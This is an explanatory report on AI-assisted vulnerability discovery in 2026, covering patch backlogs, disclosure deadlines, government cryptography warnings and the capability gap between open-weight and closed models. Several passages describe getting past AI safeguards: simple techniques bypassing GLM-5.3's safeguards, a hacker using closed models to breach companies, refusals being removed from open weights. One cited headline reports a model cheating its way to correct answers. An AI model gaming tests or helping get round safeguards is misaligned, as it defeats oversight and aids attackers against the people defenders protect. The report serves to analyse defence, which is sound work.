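At the key sizes in use today, the real attack is like the quasi-polynomial one in the top rows and needs far more computation than the attacks already known. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the reviewers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) also concluded that the work does not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

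But it does weaken the case for the standards' long-term security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed at practical sizes. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack of any kind for ordinary computers. Its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. According to Root.cz, Anthropic also published a version of its main claims for Lean, so outsiders can check much of the argument without trusting the model that produced it.

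### The warning of December 2026

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It called these findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

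The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a calmer assessment. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* says the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Read strictly, that wording would still allow for a threat that was immediate but narrow, or widespread but not immediate.

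British officials ruled out the first possibility. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said "there is no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain a matter for national security.

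Some early reports connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, including Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), published the day the warning appeared. Whitehouse said the next day that the discovery concerned other algorithms, already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that a US official had also described it as a different discovery.

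Officials have not published the method or named the algorithms or the companies. Whitehouse declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it should go to the NSA. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery makes an attack feasible or only somewhat easier. They also cannot infer the weakness from the advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography, because both governments were already giving that advice.

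The outside experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still urged businesses to adopt newer algorithms quickly. The lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring because the governments are withholding the evidence they have. Filippo Valsorda, a developer of cryptographic software, told the Wall Street Journal that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual."

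Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The same article describes technology companies as warning that the encryption underpinning the internet is no longer safe, which goes further than anything the agencies have said. The NCSC has kept its timetable, which gives organisations until 1 January 2031 to complete their most urgent changes. This suggests its officials do not expect a general collapse of encryption before then, though Whitehouse insisted that the dates were not optional.

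### Whom the limits bind

In practice, Rice's theorem doesn't limit searchers or attackers, because both can succeed on one program at a time. A proof like seL4's does limit searchers, because they will find no violation of the proved properties in the code as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It limits attackers less, because they can choose another target on the same machine, such as the hardware or a program without a proof. Memory-safe languages limit both, but only for one class of flaw and only outside the unsafe parts of the code.

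Encryption limits an attacker who wants to read intercepted messages or forge a signature. A single discovery could remove this limit and expose messages recorded earlier. Intelligence agencies already store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and no update can protect those copies.

Encryption hardly limits the search for software flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries, where programmers had implemented sound mathematics incorrectly. An attacker can also take over the phone or computer at either end, where the message has to be readable.

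## Repairing flaws: what stronger models would change for defenders

A proof like seL4's can keep flaws out of a small program, but developers of nearly all other software have to repair flaws one at a time. Models have made flaws much easier to find but have not sped up repairs as much. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. By 30 November, they had fixed 629 of the flaws Anthropic's models had found in open-source software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 1.7% of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had listed by early November.

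Most of the available figures come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software and from Project Glasswing, in which the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners.

### From discovery to an installed fix

Someone first has to check that the flaw is real. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. Anthropic then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. Help Net Security reported in September that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of 23,019 findings as of 22 May. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by 8 October, after six months of work. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would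 take almost two years, even if the models found nothing more.

Reviewers judged 90.8% of the first 1,900 findings to be real vulnerabilities, though Echo, the software supply-chain company that compiled the figures, doubts that those 1,900 were a random sample. The models' severity ratings were less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Mythos Preview rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server critical, but the program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A team that relies on the model's ratings will therefore fix some minor flaws before urgent ones.

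Anthropic then has to report the flaw. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's public list before the company reported them.

OSS Scanner, the service that curl joined in the autumn, avoids this delay by sending findings to maintainers without human review, which leaves the checking to them. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). By contrast, curl's maintainers accepted only 5 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Part of the difference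 may be that maintainers know how people use their software and which bugs they have decided not to treat as vulnerabilities.

Anthropic wrote in May that patching a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws by then, and an average based on finished repairs leaves out the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

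The number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 in May to about 4,500 in November, while the share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%. Maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities by May, and 629 of 5,087 by November.

Companies that repair their own code also have backlogs. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from 33 organisations and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, including those Anthropic found itself. One patch can fix several flaws, and a company may reasonably leave minor ones for later, so the share of serious flaws repaired could be much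 higher.

The next step is release. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than one security team now aims to have a patch running within two hours of a vulnerability's publication. Before releasing a patch, developers normally run regression tests, which check that the change has not broken anything else. If those tests take a day, a team can meet a two-hour target only by skipping them.

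Installing a repair can take longer than all the earlier steps, so a repair that looks complete to the maintainer may not have reached most users. ActiveState puts the mean time to remedy a critical public flaw at more than 60 days. This is weak evidence, because the company sells tools for managing open-source components and profits from concern about slow repairs.

### Shorter deadlines

A researcher who reports a flaw usually gives the maintainers a set time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline pressures them to act, and publication warns users of the danger if they do not. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days,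 will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

Anthropic says the old disclosure period was based on the assumption that two searchers would rarely find the same flaw, and that its researchers now see this happen more often. If an attacker is likely to find a flaw within a month, keeping it private for three months protects users less than it used to. More rediscovery could also mean that findable flaws are running out, unless the models are all missing the same ones.

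At two weeks per patch, a maintainer who receives one report can meet a 30-day deadline, but one who receives ten at once and repairs them one after another would need about 20 weeks. Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending many reports, and it tries to include a patch or a temporary protection with each. But some maintainers have missed the 90-day deadline for serious flaws, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days before it publishes the reports.

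ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 had reached 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. It also quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". A shorter deadline may change which repairs maintainers do first, but it does not give them more time to do them.

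### Repairs to the Linux kernel

Repairs went faster after OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel than they had under Glasswing. Ten days after the search began, 61 of the 948 privilege-escalation flaws had fixes in the kernel's main version, and another 43 had patches staged. Glasswing had produced 97 fixes across 281 projects by late May, more than six weeks after its launch.

OpenAI had done much of the work that other maintainers have to do themselves. It supplied a working exploit and a proposed patch for each flaw, had its researchers review both, and sent the most serious flaws first, as the kernel community advised. The kernel also has many developers whose employers pay them to maintain it, so its results may not show what a small volunteer project could achieve with the same help.

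Some of the 61 fixes may not be responses to OpenAI's reports, because other people were also finding kernel flaws. At 61 fixes every ten days, the remaining 887 would take almost five months, and distributions would then have to deliver the new version to users.

daily.dev's *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability* reports that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Linus Torvalds's remark on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports is therefore encouraging, if he is right. It would mean that maintainers had kept up with a roughly tenfold or greater increase and begun to reduce the backlog.

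### Patches written by AI

OpenAI's model also wrote the kernel patches. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that the company gave the model the relevant source code and told it to run automated checks on each patch, follow the conventions of nearby code, and look for variants of the same flaw. Looking for variants matters because a patch can block one route to a flaw and leave another open.

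A patch can also remove a flaw but break something else. Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write some of its own patches, and a few fixed the original bug while quietly breaking other code that depended on it. The company does not say how many patches the model wrote, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI also does not say how many of its 948 kernel patches needed correction. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, projects had merged dozens of patches by late June. Maintainers found those patches acceptable, but the unmerged ones may simply have been waiting for review.

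Without an error rate, nobody can say how far automated patching would shorten the queue. If 5% of the 948 kernel patches had a serious fault, reviewers would have to catch about 47 bad ones. Rerunning the exploit quickly shows whether a patch blocks that particular attack, but checking that nothing else broke requires good regression tests, which many older projects lack.

### How a backlog grows

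If a queue starts with B₀ items, λ arrive each week and people clear μ, the number left after t weeks is

B(t) = B₀ + (λ − μ)t.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, compares two snapshots taken 55 days apart of Anthropic's public ledger of findings.

| | 8 September | 2 November | Change per week |
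|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +1,503 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 | +2 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +22 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +212 |
| Still open | 25,704 | 35,660 | +1,267 |

Anthropic and the maintainers together cleared about 236 findings a week, mostly by marking them as duplicates, while 1,503 arrived. If both rates continued for a year, about 101,500 findings would be open. To keep the backlog from growing, they would have to clear findings 6.4 times as fast. Even if Anthropic stopped scanning, the existing backlog would take almost three years to clear at the current rate.

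VulnCheck calls the small number of fixes a staggering failure, but the ledger probably undercounts them. In September it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The dashboard count rose to 629 by the end of November, an average of about 18 fixes a week instead of 2. Even at that rate, the backlog would grow by about 1,250 a week. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large, irregular batches, so 1,503 is an average across those uploads. Most of the duplicates may have existed for months before anyone recorded them.

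The calculation covers every finding, including thousands that Anthropic has not yet reported, so it does not describe any one maintainer's workload. It also treats λ as fixed, though Anthropic decides how much to scan. Defenders can slow their own search to match the pace of repair, but they have no control over how fast attackers search.

### The coming year under three assumptions

Future model ability affects both rates. As a rough guide, AISI's time horizons would grow about sixfold in a year on the recent trend and about 17-fold on the faster one. Neither figure can be used to predict how many flaws a model will find, because software may have few left to discover, even for a model that can work on longer tasks.

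| What defenders would see | Ability stays flat | Ability rises on the recent trend | Ability rises faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | High for some months, then lower | A new wave after each strong model | More than people can read |
| Model cost per flaw | Rises in code already searched | Falls with each strong model | Falls to a small part of the total cost |
| Repeated scans of the same code | Fewer finds each time | Fewer with the same model, more with the next | Many finds, then very few if the supply runs out |
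| Checks on new code before release | Catch familiar flaws but keep the same blind spots | Catch more, but older releases need new scans | Become essential, because attackers can scan each release at once |

If models' ability to find vulnerabilities stayed flat, the number of reports would not drop immediately, because more people are gaining access to current models and many projects have had few scans or none. Maintainers would have time to catch up, and scans of their code would gradually find less, though the models would still miss the same kinds of flaws.

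If the recent trend continued, maintainers would have to search old code again whenever a much better model appeared. OpenAI's cost of finding each privilege escalation flaw in the kernel fell by more than half between July and October. If it kept falling by the same proportion every three months, it would be about $40 by the following October. Two searches with different systems are too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows how quickly finding a flaw could come to cost less than an hour of a maintainer's time. Checking and repairing flaws would then be most of the cost.

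Faster progress would make human review of every report impractical. Defenders would need software to reproduce flaws, reject duplicates and test patches, with people reviewing the most serious cases. But if a model could recognise nearly every flaw in a heavily maintained program, and the maintainers repaired them all, later models would find little in the old code. The maintainers would first have to complete several years' worth of repairs in a short time.

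Some new code is already checked quickly. OpenAI reported in June that its researchers had found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and that Google's developers had repaired three of them within days of their introduction. Finding them before release would have been better, since users would not have needed an update.

OSS Scanner could help show which assumption is correct. Its repeat scans look for both newly introduced flaws and old ones that earlier scans missed. If Anthropic published separate counts of the two for each model, outsiders could see whether new models were still finding flaws in unchanged code. The total alone could rise simply because programmers were writing more code.

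### Whether defenders win in the long run

Anthropic expects models as strong as Mythos Preview to eventually let developers catch flaws before release and make important software much harder to attack. It describes the present, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, as a risky interim period. Researchers made a similar argument before such models existed.

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to the summary of their cybersecurity result in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), further investment by both sides tends to help attackers when both invest little and defenders when both already invest a lot.

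A simplified calculation makes the reason clear. Suppose a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent probability p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs a share r of what it finds before the attacker can act. The attacker finds a particular flaw and can still use it with probability p(1 − rp), so its chance of having at least one usable flaw is

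1 − [1 − p(1 − rp)]ᴺ.

The table gives this chance for a program with 10 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs 90% | Defender repairs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 68% | 99.9% |

When neither side can find many flaws, better searching helps the attacker, who needs only one. Once both find most of them, further improvement helps the defender, because few remain that only the attacker has found. This reversal happens only if the defender repairs more than half of what it finds. If each side independently finds a share p of the flaws, and the defender repairs a share r of those it finds, the share the attacker can exploit is p(1 − rp), which peaks at p = 1/(2r). If r is one half or less, that share keeps rising until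 both sides find everything, so a defender that finds every flaw but repairs them slowly is worse off than one facing an attacker who can barely search.

Real defenders may do better than this, because they can search their code before releasing it and can read source code that an attacker may not have. The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently is also pessimistic if they use similar models. An attacker would then tend to find flaws the defender had already found, and quick repairs would leave fewer of them to exploit.

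*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results on whether greater investment eventually favours defence varied widely between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It also explains that while models are still improving, defenders with early access to the best one have an advantage over attackers with older ones. Near a ceiling, that advantage shrinks, and the outcome depends more on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to shift the balance towards defence as an open question.

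### Volunteers and access to the best models

The long-run argument assumes that defenders will keep investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that if attackers invest and a company does not, the attackers gain, regardless of how the balance would change if both sides invested.

Volunteer projects often have no budget to increase. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* is free, but the company intends it for projects that already keep up with serious reports, which excludes many of those with the worst backlogs. More reports would not help those projects much, but they could use people to write and test patches, as Patch the Planet provides. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patched software to users. Companies seem to recognise the problem too. In Echo's July survey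 of more than 80 US security leaders, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to spend next on more detection.

Access to strong models is also uneven. Anthropic verifies defenders before it lifts some of Claude's cybersecurity restrictions, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access. Defense Access covers analysing vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. Red Team Access, which is currently unavailable to individual researchers, adds authorised attack simulations. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and other critical equipment.

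The access level made a large difference when Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on multistage cyber operations. Without verification, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access the model completed 4, and with Red Team Access it completed 34. Defenders may not need to simulate a whole attack to repair their own software, and anyone can still use Anthropic's generally available models to review code and look for flaws. But a small company may be unable to test its network the way a capable attacker would.

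OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar division. Its Blue level gives defenders access to powerful models, and its Red level adds tools for offensive research and, for selected customers, GPT-6 Cyber. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, a hobbyist security researcher, took two hours to find a severe vulnerability affecting Ubuntu, a Linux-based operating system, using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue. Justicz said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, that finding several exploits had cost him about $5,000, and that OpenAI later seemed to have made the programme less useful for such work.

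Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to OpenAI, but far more people maintain or protect software. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative for participants who protect critical infrastructure. Money and access could narrow the gap, but verification keeps out some defenders along with attackers, and loosening it lets in more of both.

### Equipment that nobody can update

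Some machines never receive a patch, because the manufacturer has closed, an update would require a shutdown, or nobody knows the device is still connected. For these machines, r is zero in the calculation above, so every improvement in an attacker's ability makes them less safe. Anthropic's new policy partly accounts for this by allowing longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

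On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh used his post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to urge all organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also advised them to remove unnecessary internet access, know who owns each connected system, and take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively.

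Few organisations could meet the target for every flaw if serious repairs still take weeks. They can still respond within hours, for example by disconnecting a service or blocking the traffic that reaches the flaw while they test a patch. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker access to the rest, and OpenAI advises Linux users to isolate programs from the main operating system. Isolation helps even when the flaw is still unknown. A hospital that cannot take an old scanner out of service can put it on a separate network with no route to the internet.

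## Attacks and open-weight models: what stronger models would change for attackers

Attackers already use AI, but few of the attacks that British officials described in autumn 2026 depended on finding new vulnerabilities. The NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan a step, examine the result and try again. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that some attacks disabled services and others gave the attackers a foothold.

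### The rise since September

Security professionals use such frameworks to test their own networks. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays TechCrunch's account, names two that appeared in 2026, Artex and Cairn. Anyone can download them for free. Such tools look for systems reachable from the internet, try lists of weak passwords, and misuse the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

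The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that organisations had let build up over years, rather than new memory errors or even known, unpatched flaws. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the tools gave the attackers no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

The autumn attacks are therefore poor evidence about a ceiling on finding vulnerabilities. A model much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview can try a list of passwords, so such attacks could keep increasing even if the best models stopped improving.

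It is hard to tell how large the increase was. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The November total could still be small if the earlier counts were low. The NCSC had also just told organisations what to look for, so some victims may have reported attacks in November that they would not have connected with AI in June.

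The FBI has similarly warned that attackers are using AI testing tools at unprecedented speed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bureau has launched an effort against them called Countershift.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions in Britain, announced on 27 November that some of its online services were disrupted. It later confirmed that the cause was a cyberattack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack.

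Burnham's statement is provisional because investigators have not published any findings. IBTimes UK notes that the government has not named the AI tools, the methods or the people responsible. ITPro calls the attack "AI-fuelled" without qualification, which goes further than the public evidence. The DWP said there was no evidence so far that customers' data had been lost, but investigators were still checking whether the attackers had read or removed anything. Regular payments continued.

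Even if investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, the case will be evidence about the ceiling only if they also find that the attackers got in through a previously unknown flaw that a model had found. If the attackers guessed a password, the case would reveal nothing about models' ability to find vulnerabilities.

### Why a published fix helps attackers

Other attackers do exploit software flaws, and they have more to choose from. In October, Google's threat intelligence group reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of 2026, according to ITPro. Google warned that the number being exploited was following a similar path.

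If both numbers doubled, attackers were using about the same share of disclosed flaws as before, but twice as many in total. Attackers may have become more productive with AI, there may have been more of them, or investigators may have become better at noticing exploitation. The figures do not separate these explanations.

Each disclosure can help attackers as well as defenders. Open-source developers publish the lines they change, and anyone can compare other programs before and after an update. The difference often points to the flaw. An attacker who studies it knows that the flaw is real and that every machine without the update still has it, which removes most of the uncertainty of searching for zero-days.

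In *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. That assessment predates Mythos Preview by almost a year, so the interval may be shorter now.

A September 2026 test shows how quickly a model can do part of the work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw, and the model combined the two into a working exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this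 took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. This was a single success in a laboratory, so it does not show how soon criminals exploit a typical flaw.

Faster exploits do not harm all organisations equally. Suppose that machines receive an update at a constant rate, with an average delay of D days. The share still vulnerable t days after the fix appears is then

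e^(−t/D).

| Average delay before installing the fix | Still vulnerable if the exploit takes 10 days | If it takes 1 day | If it takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| 14 days | 49% | 93% | 98% |
| 2 days | 0.7% | 61% | 85% |

An organisation that takes two months to install updates was already exposed when attackers needed ten days to develop an exploit, so faster development makes little difference to it. An organisation that takes two days was almost safe from those attackers, but it loses most of that protection if they can develop exploits much faster. This is a reason for the NCSC's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, although serious repairs often take weeks.

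### Measuring the open-weight gap

The companies that develop the most capable models can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts, but they lose these controls once a model's files are public. AISI points out that users can also remove the refusals a developer trained into an open-weight model. So how soon attackers get a strong model without restrictions depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

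In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. It tested GLM-5.2, also from Zhipu AI, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

The first comparison used 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to eight that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

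AISI also ran both models ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for this work. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models on this test by more than the headline range of 4 to 7 months.

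AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the newer estimate is based on two models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from few ranges. It did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

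The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

A joint British and American test in July suggested that a large gap remained. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The difference in scores does not directly show how many months behind Kimi K3 is, because scores on exploit tests tend to stay low and then jump.

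#### GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, released in August, seems to have repeated at least part of the April jump. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown vulnerabilities, and in one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

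GLM-5.3 appeared four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and benefits if governments and customers see open-weight rivals as dangerous. However, CAISI had independently found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

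GLM-5.3 is further behind closed models on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares them on Epoch AI's security index. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. It followed a progression Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a gap of about eight months.

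| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or group it resembles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
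| Irregular, attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | About 8 months |

The gap tends to be shorter on separate tasks than on long attacks with many dependent steps. Open-weight models may therefore help a skilled attacker, who can supply the plan, some months before the models can run the same attack alone.

Memorisation may also make GLM-5.3 look better at finding vulnerabilities than it is. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorised the original code can identify what changed, but that doesn't help it find an unknown flaw in the original. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation does not necessarily distort the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

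### When open-weight models might catch up

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would match it between early January and early April 2027. With Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months, the date would be March or early April, and with the gap AISI measured in 2025, it would be March to July. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so with a gap of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between mid-March and mid-June.

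The NCSC's forecast is similar but less precise. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as estimating the lag at 4 to 6 months and saying that open-weight models comparable to Astra would likely become available during 2027. Haigh relied on AISI's work, so his forecast does not independently support the projection.

An open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber could arrive before users have installed fixes for all 948 Linux kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November, so a comparable open-weight model could arrive between March and June. At their October pace, kernel maintainers would finish repairing the flaws in about March, and users would still have to install the updates.

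Several developments could widen the gap. Chinese developers may have relied on distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government to consider restricting open releases linked to unauthorised distillation. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on chips that the US bars from export to China, and Moonshot has not responded. If the allegations are right, stricter enforcement could slow these developers. American companies also offer their strongest security models only to vetted customers, so there are fewer outputs to copy. A developer might also decide its next model is too dangerous to publish.

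The gap could equally close. It narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, and pauses at the leading American companies would give others time to catch up. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of only four months since January, though this finding was about general ability rather than security alone. Anyone can also train an open-weight model further on security tasks or build a better scaffold around it.

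Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the NCSC said that attackers combine their frameworks with either cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The security company OALABS reconstructed his work from a copy of the files he kept on a compromised machine. The closed models' safeguards evidently did not stop him, so attackers can gain an ability before an open-weight model with that ability is released, and they have it by the release date at the latest.

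Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines without sending confidential code to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack could stop millions more. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Publishing a model helps defenders most if they can act on what it finds.

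### The coming year for three kinds of attacker
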